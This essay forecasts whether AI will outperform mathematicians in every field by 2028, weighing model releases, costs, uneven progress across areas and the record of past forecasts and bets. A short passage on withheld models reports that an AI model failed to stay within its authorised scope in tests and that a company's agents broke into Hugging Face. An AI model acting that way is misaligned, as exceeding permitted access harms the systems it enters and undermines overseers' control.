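These figures come second-hand from a humorous blog post, so they deserve caution. GPT-6.2 Astra had been public for only nine days. If all 168 entries came from that model, she was adding nearly 19 a day, which would leave little time to check whether each problem was open and whether its Lean statement matched it. Even if only a few dozen results were correct and new, the catalogue would show that released models can solve open problems for someone without a mathematics degree, though not that the problems were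 important.

Better-documented results also come from released models. Mathematicians solved five open problems with help from Meta's Muse Spark, which they used through an ordinary chat window. ProofCouncil, which academics built, solved nine of the ten First Proof problems in October.

On a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a pre-release GPT-6 Astra solved only two of 68 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open ones in Bloom's database. The model had to write its proofs in Lean, with no help and a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's internal model later had a success rate of 9.3% on its 4,000 problems, but the two sets of problems are too different for this to measure the gap between the models. OpenAI called the internal model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, according to ClawBeat's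 *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026).

Mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases have asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused, saying such tests help it develop better tools for science. So the most impressive results will probably keep coming from systems that Litt could not count when they first appear.

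### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI also announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. Another pause followed in late September.

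All of these decisions can delay public access to a model that is better at mathematics, though none of them was about mathematics. The delays have been short so far. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two to seven weeks after OpenAI had planned to release the withheld model, depending on the intended date in October.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public, according to Exame. Options under discussion include keeping future frontier models inside the companies and no longer training more advanced ones. Neither company has adopted either option as a general policy, but Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety.

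The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages secret. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, the company is continuing some work on cryptography, but staff may not ask the models about it or have them do open-ended research in the area.

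The order applies to OpenAI's own researchers and does not directly limit what customers can ask, but a company worried about its own staff doing such research may well restrict it in its products too. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. If public models also refused research questions about encryption, human specialists could stay ahead of them in that area of mathematics even though a stronger system existed.

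This could make the claim about every area false, depending on how areas are listed. Cryptography is not one of the 63 top-level classes of the Mathematics Subject Classification, but it has its own class at the finest level. It also overlaps with number theory and computational complexity. A narrow restriction would leave most of both fields unrestricted, but a cautious one might block a lot of harmless research.

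### How long outsiders wait

A few dated cases give a rough idea of the delay between an ability appearing inside a company and outsiders getting it:

| Ability | Evidence inside a company | Access for outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving about half of a First Proof round | February 2026 | By June 2026, with academic harnesses | About four months at most |
| OpenAI's ten August results | By 1 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September 2026 | About a month |
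| The Navier–Stokes result and the October release | 5 September 2026 | None by 29 November 2026 | At least 85 days |

The first row compares different sets of problems. In February, OpenAI's internal model solved about five problems and the best public models solved two. By June, an academic team using public models could solve six or seven problems from a new set. The second row assumes that the released GPT-6 Astra was as good at mathematics as the internal version that produced the August results.

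The two finished cases suggest a delay of one to four months. That forecast is probably too short, because a model that a company holds back for a year can't count as a finished case until the year is over. The third delay will soon pass three months, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it will end. A company may also have an ability for some time before announcing it.

Even before the safety pauses, companies did not always release models quickly. When OpenAI announced its olympiad model in July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reported that the company said it had no plans to release that model or a similar one in the coming months, because it was a research project.

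If public release takes one to four months, a company would need a good enough system by between mid-March and mid-June 2028 for the public to have it on 17 July. It would need the system even earlier for mathematicians to have time to test it.

### What a result costs

OpenAI says that its average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), at a cost of $100 to $1,000. The upper figure is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's public launch price of $50 per million output tokens, at which 20 million tokens would have cost $1,000. The internal model may be more expensive to run.

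The company's average covers the results, not the failures. To find what one success costs, we have to divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. At $500 per attempt and a success rate of 9.3%, a success costs 500 ÷ 0.093, or about $5,400. Counting only the full solutions, which make up 5.9% of the problems, raises this to about $8,500:

| Cost of each attempt | Cost per published result | Cost per full solution |
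|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,100 | $1,700 |
| $500 | $5,400 | $8,500 |
| $1,000 | $10,800 | $17,000 |

These figures assume that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Failures may cost more if the model keeps trying until it runs out of time. If each success cost $500 and each failure $1,500, a published result would cost about $15,000.

OpenAI put the total cost of finding its ten August solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, again leaving out the failures. Willison read the $2,000 as the cost of each solution.

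#### Compared with a mathematician

Suppose a mathematician costs a university $200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, or about $4,000 a week. Then $5,400 pays for about seven working days. A specialist who could reliably solve one of the October problems in less time would be cheaper than the model.

That seems unlikely for problems that had stayed open for years. A fair comparison also has to count mathematicians' failures. If a specialist spent four weeks on each problem and solved one in five, each solution would cost $80,000, about fifteen times as much as the model's.

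First Proof reports how long some of its questions took mathematicians. At $4,000 a week, Larry Guth's question, which took him two weeks at a third of his time, cost about $2,700. The question that took Butkovsky and his colleagues four to five weeks cost at least $16,000. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for a total of $36, or about $5 per solution, while ProofCouncil's nine solutions cost about $210 each. The problems were different, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. When AI succeeds on short research problems, it is already far cheaper than specialists.

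Costs rise steeply with difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. At up to $300 per problem attempted, the run cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. All attempts on the benchmark together cost over $220,000 and reportedly produced five solutions, at about $44,000 each. Both per-solution figures are within the $100,000 per paper allowed by Litt's bet with Besiroglu. The Navier–Stokes result would exceed that limit, since OpenAI spent millions of dollars running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

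Checking a proof can cost more than finding it. In the June round of First Proof, 30 mathematicians spent about two days grading 39 solutions. At $800 a day each, that is roughly $1,200 per solution, for proofs of only a few pages. Lean can reduce this cost but not remove it.

Prices are also falling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra that are 20% lower than those for GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than three months. For most problems, then, cost is unlikely to keep AI from surpassing mathematicians by 2028.

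The hardest problems may be an exception. One million dollars would pay a mathematician for five years, and specialists had together spent far longer than that on the Navier–Stokes equations. A few million dollars may therefore be a good price for a company. A mathematics department could not afford it, so even if OpenAI released the same model now, hardly any mathematician could use it in the way that produced its most famous result.

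## Whether every area would be overtaken at the same time

The claim about every area would be false if specialists kept their lead in just one of the arXiv's 32 mathematics categories, even if an AI system were far ahead in the other 31. The answer for 2028 therefore depends on whether AI overtakes mathematicians in all areas at about the same time or in some areas years after others. Many people who expect it to happen at about the same time compare mathematics with chess and Go, two games in which computers became far stronger than people.

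### The case for one date

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compared mathematics to Go on 21 May 2026 at a summit in New York held by the software company Sana (2026). *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he described mathematics as a closed system, in which AI can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, started by imitating experts and became far stronger once it produced its own games to learn from. Hinton expects language models to improve in the same way and to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade.

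He also described how a model could learn without new data, by reasoning from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. For example, a model might believe that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n. If it then works out that n = 40 gives 41 × 41, it has to give up that belief or find a mistake in the calculation. This could also work in topology or logic, since it needs only the ability to reason.

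*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues in more detail that researchers have needed relatively little effort to build AI that beats people at tasks where a computer can easily judge success, such as board games and video games. By this argument, the same should be true in every area of mathematics, because proofs in all of them are either valid or invalid.

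Developers also train one general model rather than a separate system for each area. A single OpenAI model produced the ten results of August 2026, which came from eight fields. Some of AI's strengths, such as its stamina, are also useful in every area. According to Physics World, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora said that AI is better than humans because "it's basically tireless".

Progress in one area can also spread to others. The day before Hinton spoke, OpenAI announced that its model had used algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the solution came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had even wider effects, because it completed every proof that had assumed the hypothesis.

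The argument that AI would overtake mathematicians in every area at the same time has two premises. The first is that a proof checker lets AI train itself in every area, and the second is that a general model improves in all areas at once.

### What chess and Go have that mathematics lacks

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a clear example of a system that trained itself. It started with only the rules of the game and played against itself. Each game scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero used these scores to get better at predicting the winner, and it learned to prefer the moves that looked best after searching ahead. Its opponent improved as it did. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, it was stronger than the best chess program of the time.

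A proof checker can replace the game score, but AlphaZero also never ran out of suitable tasks, because it could always play another game against an opponent of its own strength. In mathematics, someone has to supply the next problem. Developers could train a second model to invent problems and reward it when the first model solves about half of them. The two models might then work on ever larger multiplications or ever more contrived inequalities and learn nothing about topology. The *Superhuman math AI* essay recognises this difficulty and says that the invented problems must cover most of the mathematics that interests people and rise in difficulty by small enough steps. In 2025 its author thought that existing language models, with careful prompting or extra training, might be able to supply such problems.

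Mathematics also has no fixed set of moves. White has 20 possible first moves in chess, and the first player in Go has 361, but a proof can begin with any definition or intermediate result that someone can think of. A game always ends with a result, but a failed search for a proof does not show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

A checker also rewards a valid proof whether or not the theorem was worth proving. A commenter on the essay *Superhuman math AI* wrote that, judging by what some mathematicians say, the main bottleneck is deciding what to prove. AI could therefore take longer to surpass mathematicians in category theory, where definitions and frameworks are a larger part of the work, than in combinatorics.

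Computers did not surpass the best human players at chess and Go at the same time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, only in 2016. Both games have clear rules and a final result, but the methods that worked in chess were bad at judging Go positions. AlphaZero later mastered both games within days using one method, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each. So a clear test of success does not guarantee that AI will overtake humans in every area at the same time, but a sufficiently general method can bring the dates close together.

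Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", named after a move AlphaGo made in its second game against Lee that hardly any professional would have played. AlphaGo won that game, but Lee won the fourth after finding a move that AlphaGo handled badly. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. So a system can beat every human on average and still have weak spots. Lee's win would count in a comparison with specialists working without AI, but Pelrine's would not, because he learned the trick from a computer.

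### Whether general models improve everywhere at once

Language models have an advantage over AlphaZero here, because one network handles every area and training on one kind of problem can help with another. The fields OpenAI listed in August included high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography, but not topology or algebraic geometry. In its October release, OpenAI claimed major results in both.

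The October release was broad but incomplete. According to Engadget, OpenAI said in September that its models had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across "most areas of mathematics". Leech and colleagues report that the October release has apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important, which leaves 410 without one.

Even a model that improves at the same speed in every area can reach the specialists' level in some areas sooner than in others. Suppose it scores 70 in one area and 40 in another, gains 10 points in each every three months, and needs 90 to match the best specialist. It will catch up after six months in the first area and fifteen months in the second.

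AI may also improve faster in some areas than in others. *Superhuman math AI*, an essay that considers such AI plausible, predicts that as AI moves beyond human level, its ability in specialist areas will depend increasingly on intuitions tuned to each area. It adds that specialised mathematical skills seem to transfer poorly between areas even in people, and that machine learning systems are generally worse at transfer. This is a reason to expect AI to overtake mathematicians at different times in different areas.

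### Why some areas might hold out

#### Uneven coverage in Mathlib

Volunteers built much of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, around their own interests, and in 2025 it covered algebra, number theory and category theory in much more depth than partial differential equations or geometric topology. A number theorist could often state a new theorem in a few lines, while a geometric topologist might first have to write hundreds of lines of definitions. Models trained on Lean proofs will have less to learn from in areas like geometric topology.

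AI's successes do not follow this pattern very closely. None of the 38 October results in Xie's sample is mainly about category theory, which is well covered, and OpenAI fully formalised its Navier–Stokes result even though partial differential equations were poorly covered. The length of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can also write the missing parts itself.

Models may not need Lean to learn mathematics, either. More than half of the October results had no Lean proof. A commenter on the essay *Superhuman math AI* guessed that the olympiad results of July 2025 came from models that had learned to check ordinary written proofs, and the author agreed that formalisation had not driven those results. The autumn results therefore suggest that Lean's uneven coverage is a minor obstacle to finding proofs. It can still delay confirming them, because people have to read any new definitions a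 statement depends on.

#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Papers contain finished arguments and leave out most of the experience behind them. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that human proofs are often full of gaps and unstated assumptions and rely on a community's background understanding. Litt said in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI that when he tells his students how to think about an object, they get only a hint until they have played with it themselves. Since models learn mostly from text, areas where experts pass on much of their knowledge in conversation should be harder for them to master.

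Litt saw signs of this. When he asked a model to prove something in algebraic geometry, it mostly looked for the result in the literature and perhaps added one or two steps. On combinatorics questions, it made a real attempt. He admitted that this was only an impression, but some of Epoch AI's measurements fit it. Each FrontierMath problem has ratings for how much background knowledge, execution and creativity it needs. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more obscure background or longer calculations, but the creativity rating made no difference. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern.

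OpenAI claims to have proved the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence against this obstacle in algebraic geometry. In January, Litt said there seemed to be no ideas for proving the general conjecture.

The obstacle may be more serious in new subjects. Litt's example was Gestalten, a new kind of space that Peter Scholze is developing. In January no model had information about it without looking it up. Models could find the paper online, but Litt said they could not develop a feel for the object by playing with examples and special cases. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence on this point, because mathematicians have been writing about its main tools for decades. A better test would use a theory that appeared after a model's training ended. Researchers could give the model the first few papers on the theory and ask it questions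 whose answers specialists have found but not published.

#### Pictures and unwritten conventions

Topologists often argue by drawing. To show that two tangled loops are the same knot, a topologist may draw a few stages of the untangling and trust the reader to see how each leads to the next. The reader also has to know the conventions, such as which changes to a drawing make no difference. Putting all this into words can be hard, but it is sometimes possible. Kurt Reidemeister proved in the 1920s that three simple moves are enough to turn any drawing of a knot into any other drawing of the same knot. A computer can therefore work with lists of crossings and moves, though it may need hundreds of moves for an argument that a topologist makes in three pictures.

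Greg Burnham, who interviewed Litt for Epoch AI, wondered whether models were weak at spatial reasoning and did best when they could manipulate symbols. Litt was sceptical because mathematicians think in very different ways, and some geometers cannot form mental images at all.

The October release supports Litt. It contains claims about the Hilbert–Smith conjecture in topology and the nearby Lagrangian conjecture in symplectic geometry, another area where pictures are important. But the models may have avoided the pictures rather than learned to use them. In the two solutions that impressed Roman Sauer, the model replaced a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory. The Kervaire invariant problem, another October claim, belongs to a part of topology that relies heavily on algebra. Problems about knots and four-dimensional spaces, which nobody knows how to translate well into symbols,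 would be a better test of whether the need for pictures still limits AI.

#### Long arguments

The longer a proof is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a proof of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a proof of 5,000 steps has less than a 1% chance. Areas where important proofs run to hundreds of pages should therefore be harder for AI. A reliable checker removes most of this disadvantage, since the model can use it to find a wrong step and try again.

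In January, Litt thought long tasks were the biggest obstacle to autonomous research. He said that models couldn't do anything that takes a person six months, and that his own ideas usually came after months of thinking about a problem. The autumn results weaken this argument more than they weaken the other arguments. OpenAI's paper on the zeros of the zeta function is 199 pages long, and the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had about 17 million lines.

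Companies can also run many agents in parallel instead of having one think for months. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for 88 hours, or about 100 years of combined running time, and no single agent had to keep track of its ideas for half a year. But Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis for six weeks, so that proof does not show that AI can manage a long project alone. Long projects probably remain difficult for AI where neither Lean nor another model can reliably check the steps.

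#### A shortage of suitable problems

Models learn only from problems they can sometimes solve. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 94% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no success and teach it nothing. An area therefore needs many problems at every level of difficulty.

Combinatorics has problems at many levels of difficulty, from school contests to the Erdős problems. Other areas have a large gap between textbook exercises and research questions, some of which take pages to state. Litt guessed that training data was easier to generate for inequalities than for algebraic geometry. He said that in some parts of algebraic geometry, an ordinary program could not check the answer to any question. He also suspected that experts in optimisation at OpenAI had produced data for their own subject. If so, a model's strengths would depend partly on whom a company employs.

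OpenAI was able to collect 4,000 open problems, and the solutions it claims extend far beyond areas that resemble contest mathematics. Either the company found ways to train in the other areas or skills learned elsewhere carried over. Either way, the shortage matters less, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show which explanation is right.

Areas that mainly produce better methods could still be harder to train for. In January, Litt named optimisation as one of AI's stronger areas, yet none of the 38 results that Xie examined is in optimisation, perhaps because the area has few famous conjectures to settle.

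#### Too few people to judge

Litt said that in many specialised topics, about ten people know what the words in a problem mean. He guessed that fewer than 20 people were working on the p-curvature conjecture, which he has thought about a lot. Such small fields could favour AI, because a problem that ten people have barely had time to consider may not be very difficult. AI also has fewer human competitors in a small field.

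But a field with few experts also has few people who can tell a good result from nonsense. In September and October 2025, Litt counted 12 or 13 papers in the arXiv's algebraic geometry section that mentioned the Hodge conjecture in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, probably written by language models. Earlier papers of this kind had taken him ten seconds to dismiss, but these took a few minutes each. In a larger field, more people could share this work.

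The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day have made the shortage worse, even with Lean to check some of the proofs. AI might surpass the specialists in a small area long before anyone can show that it has. That delay doesn't affect whether the claim about 2028 is true, but it could easily make Litt's market resolve no.

### How long ability could stay jagged

Researchers call an AI system jagged when it does well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Litt told Epoch AI that we should think of a model as a mathematician who is good at some problems and bad at others. There are thousands of mathematicians, who think in very different ways, but only three or four leading models, which tended to solve the same benchmark problems. On this view, AI could get much better and still be worse than some human in some area. Litt pointed out that even a mathematician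 as good as the Fields medallist Maxim Kontsevich does not make other mathematicians unnecessary.

The usual reply is that AI has since produced results in areas people thought were safe. Litt himself said in January that models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. By the end of November, the most famous AI result was in number theory, and OpenAI had claimed a major case of the Hodge conjecture.

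These results are stronger evidence against the list of weak areas than against the argument that AI's abilities are uneven. Litt had warned against reading too much into which problems were hard for the models, because there were so few models to look at. If AI is like a mathematician with unusual strengths and weaknesses, its weaknesses may now be in other areas. A famous theorem in number theory does not show that AI is better than the best specialist on every kind of question in that field.

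The reply is stronger if it is about how quickly gaps close. Algebraic geometry was a recognised weakness in January and the subject of a major claim in October. Topology was not on OpenAI's August list, but there were several claims in it two months later. If gaps usually close this fast, AI could be much weaker in some areas than others at any given moment and still overtake people in all of them within a year or two. But these examples include only areas where AI has already had success. An area where AI needs ten years to succeed cannot be among them yet, so they make the typical delay look too short.

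Litt's comparison with human mathematicians also suggests a way to measure jaggedness. Researchers could give several models and several specialists in an area the same new problems, and count those that at least one specialist solves but no model does. If that number falls toward zero in area after area, the models' weak spots are disappearing. If the models' average score rises while the number stays the same, Litt's January argument still holds.

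### The last area sets the date

AI surpasses mathematicians in every area only when it has done so in the slowest one. Suppose that each of 32 areas is equally likely to be overtaken at any time in the next 36 months, independently of the others. The average area is overtaken after 18 months, but the last one is overtaken, on average, after about 35. A forecast for mathematics as a whole can therefore be right about the typical area but far too early for all of them.

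People's choices could further delay AI's overtaking of the last area. Burnham suggested that mathematicians might move toward the kinds of mathematics that AI is bad at. The last areas would then attract some of the best mathematicians. AI companies could respond by concentrating on those areas too, especially if surpassing people in every area became worth advertising. A restriction like the one OpenAI reportedly imposed on cryptography research could instead keep AI out of a single area for years.

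### The arithmetic of "every"

The chance that AI surpasses mathematicians in every area can be much lower than the chance that it does so in any given area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 98% chance of surpassing them in each area by the deadline, and that the areas are independent. The chance that it succeeds in all 32 of arXiv's mathematics categories is then 0.98³², or about 52%. For the 63 top-level classes of the Mathematics Subject Classification, it is 0.98⁶³, or about 28%.

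The areas are not really independent, because one model may serve them all. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI development goes well, in which case AI has a 99% chance in each area. Otherwise, its chance in each area is only 30%. Each area then has an overall chance of

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.783, or about 78%.

The chance that all 32 areas fall is

0.7 × 0.99³² + 0.3 × 0.30³² = 0.507, or about 51%.

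The second term is practically zero, since AI would need to be lucky in all 32 areas. The average chance per area has dropped from 98% to 78%, but the chance of success in all 32 has hardly changed. If each area had an independent 78% chance, the chance of success in all of them would be about 1 in 2,500.

| Number of areas | 98% each, independent | 78% each, independent | 78% each, with a shared cause |
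|---|---|---|---|
| 32 arXiv categories | 52% | 0.04% | 51% |
| 63 top-level subject classes | 28% | 0.00002% | 37% |
| 529 second-level subject classes | 0.002% | Practically zero | 0.3% |

With 63 classes, AI is more likely to surpass mathematicians in every area if its success has a shared cause than if the areas are independent, even though its average chance per area is 20 percentage points lower with the shared cause. So the average matters less to the claim than how strongly the areas are linked and how finely we divide mathematics.

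One difficult area can matter as much as all the others together. Suppose AI has a 99% chance of surpassing all human mathematicians in each of 31 areas and a 50% chance in the last. The average chance is still above 97%, but the chance of surpassing them in all 32 is only 37% if the areas are independent. A forecaster should therefore spend more time on the areas where AI looks weakest than on improving the estimate for a typical area.

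A single cause can also hold AI back in many or all areas at once. A long pause in training would hold it back in every area, as would keeping the best models private if the claim requires public access. If AI remained unable to create good theories, it would fall short in many areas. In the example, these possibilities are part of the 30% chance that development goes badly, so the chance of complete success stays below about 70% however good AI becomes if development goes well.

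The bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic, because AI is likely to overtake humans in closely related classes at about the same time. Dividing number theory into twenty parts does not create twenty independent outcomes if the same methods work in all of them. Litt's criteria do not specify how finely to divide mathematics, and he is unlikely to check 529 classes before he settles his market.

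## Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

The percentages in those calculations are invented, but traders and mathematicians have made real forecasts about AI in mathematics. As of December 2026, enough of these have reached their deadlines to show where forecasters tend to go wrong.

### Market prices

On 25 July 2025, eight days after Litt opened his market on Manifold, traders put the chance of a yes at 34%. By 3 August this had fallen to 30%. The number of traders had grown only from 84 to 87, so a few trades may explain the whole drop. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no later price. The 30% price predates almost everything AI has achieved in research mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't show what traders think now.

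Manifold's traders bet play money, so they have little reason to correct a price on a question that takes three years to settle. One commenter declined to bet because of the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can only observe futures in which they survive. Traders who expect AI this powerful to kill everyone will bet too little on yes, because they don't expect to be alive to collect their winnings, and this will make the price too low.

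On 19 April 2026, the 293 traders in the market on Litt's bet with Besiroglu put the chance that AI could write *Annals*-quality papers by March 2030 at 63%. A day earlier, the PhD student's theorem-proving market on Manifold stood at 18%, but only 12 people had traded in it, for a total of 304 units of play money. New users get 1,000 units, so one newcomer could have moved the price a long way.

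These prices are hard to reconcile. Traders gave AI a 30% chance of outperforming most mathematicians at all kinds of research by July 2028, but later gave it only 18% for proving theorems by the end of 2030. The student's market sets a higher human standard, but thin trading probably explains much of the difference.

In the comments on the bet, a trader called Bayesian gave AI more than a 70% chance of becoming competitive with mathematicians by 2030, but less than a 35% chance of becoming dominant. This implies that if AI does become competitive by 2030, it has less than a 50% chance of also being dominant by then. Bayesian reasoned that some parts of mathematics are like chess and some are not.

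### What mathematicians expect

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI he was "quite confident" that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do, but he gave no date. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in the blog post *Requiem for a Field?*, understood Tsimerman to mean that people would be unable to compete with AI at problem-solving within a few years. A commenter pointed out that Tsimerman had been contrasting problem-solving in research with theory-building. The rough timescale of a few years therefore applies only to problem-solving, which is part of what Litt's market requires. Woit had not yet seen AI do anything new and important that he would care about, but thought this might be just a matter of time.

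In May 2026, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, that is, by 2036. His forecast could come true even if AI is still behind in several areas at the end of 2028.

Terence Tao expects people to stay involved for longer. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that teams of humans and AI would "dominate mathematics for a lot longer", according to Hvylya. He said AI was very good at some things and terrible at others. A mathematician and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, which is consistent with his forecast, but Claude's large share of the work suggests that the human part may be shrinking.

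The Understanding AI article draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress. Many were optimistic about AI's near-term effect on their own work, and a fair number seemed to expect it to complement mathematicians rather than replace them. The interviews were not a poll, so they give no percentage for 2028.

Litt's expectations are now close to Tsimerman's. In his September essay, Litt assumed that AI would soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, though he noted that his proposals for universities needed only a weaker assumption. He also advised mathematicians against reorganising their profession around what AI still does worse than people, such as exposition, because models improve much faster than universities adapt.

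### The bet that Litt lost

In March 2025, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, according to Be Giant. At those stakes, Litt would make money on average only if he had more than a 75% chance of winning. At the time, he thought AI would probably do high-quality research within a couple of decades but was "quite unlikely" to write an *Annals* paper on its own by 2030.

By February 2026 he expected to lose. In the essay that Marginal Revolution quotes, he wrote that he had been poorly calibrated even about what existing models could do, let alone the next ones. At April's market price of 63%, his expected loss on the bet was $380 (0.63 × $750 − 0.37 × $250). He conceded in early August, shortly after OpenAI announced its ten results and more than three and a half years before the deadline.

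Litt's concession was also partly a forecast, since he told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the bet's condition but would do so very soon. No AI-generated paper had appeared in the *Annals*, though the bet only required papers of that quality.

He gave two reasons for his mistake about timing. Models acquired some of the skills they lacked more easily than he had expected, and they turned out not to need others because they could compensate with superhuman strengths, such as how much they know.

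Litt also erred in the other direction, by assuming that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August he said this was definitely not true, and that AI's high-quality work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He added that it might become true within a year.

A commenter on the bet's market had made the same assumption. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so the commenter calculated that AI could match its yearly output for $4 million, at $100,000 per paper. For $400 million, AI could produce a hundred times as much, which the commenter valued above a year of all human mathematical research. The calculation fails if AI can write only certain kinds of paper, because the ten-thousandth paper of the same kind is worth much less than the first.

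Litt expected AI to take longer than it did to meet the bet's standard, and he overestimated what else it would be able to do by then. People who cite his loss as evidence that AI will soon surpass mathematicians in every area usually mention only the timing error.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, the median forecast of 65 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in April 2044, according to a list of similar questions beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). thezvi reports that the forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* also gives 2035. Forecasters had therefore brought their date forward by several years in four months, but it was still years later than the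 announcement.

The median makes the forecasters look worse than they were. In July 2025, they put a 25% chance on a resolution before 19 June 2030 and a 25% chance on one after February 2075. An event given a 25% chance should happen about one time in four, so a proof before mid-2030 would not by itself show that they were badly wrong. A proof in 2026 was more surprising, because most of that 25% was presumably for later years. thezvi also cautions that many forecasters do not update their forecasts continuously, so the true expectation just before the proof was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

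Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems as a group were less pessimistic. In January 2025, 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave a 58% chance. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance that AI would solve one between 2025 and 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave almost as high a chance, 27%, to a solution before 2030, even though that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

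Small groups gave very different answers. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in December 2059, fifteen years later than the larger group had predicted in July.

Traders on Manifold were also mostly doubtful. In October 2025, traders in *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof at 86% and the chance of a proof by people and AI together at 8%. By February 2026, those figures were 75% and 20%. A proof counts only if it is published as a peer-reviewed paper in a prestigious journal, so the market could resolve as "no proof" even if someone finds a proof but publication takes too long. In June 2026, CoinRithm listed a broader Manifold market, on whether an AI program would resolve the hypothesis before 2035, at 42%.

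Tao's forecast is the one people quote most, but accounts of it differ. According to thezvi, he said 35 days before the announcement that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and estimated that a proof would come in "maybe 2050". Hindustan Times reports that he thought people and AI might be able to prove it by 2050, while The New Indian Express reports that he said no one could expect a solution before then. A proof in 2026 is consistent with the Hindustan Times version but contradicts The New Indian Express's. All three versions suggest that he did not expect a proof within weeks.

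Tao may have been closer to right about what kind of proof to expect. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he said in March that mathematicians valued problems like this one because solving them would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge described his starting point as a combination of two quite different ideas. If specialists confirm that these ideas had not been connected before, Tao would have been right that a new connection was needed and wrong only about how soon AI could help find it.

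Claude was no better at forecasting its own success. According to thezvi, when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

A few people were right. On 21 December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet that a proof would exist by the end of 2026, and he won $200, apparently from Litt, with 41 days to spare. The bet was at even odds, and nearly everyone thought the chance was below 50%, so Litt's side looked attractive. A social media user called Myk was more precise, writing a story in July 2026 in which the hypothesis falls on 21 November, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. But in the same story Gödel's theorem falls in February 2027. When thousands of people make predictions, a few will hit the right day by chance, and those are the ones people repeat afterwards.

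### Forecasts that came too early

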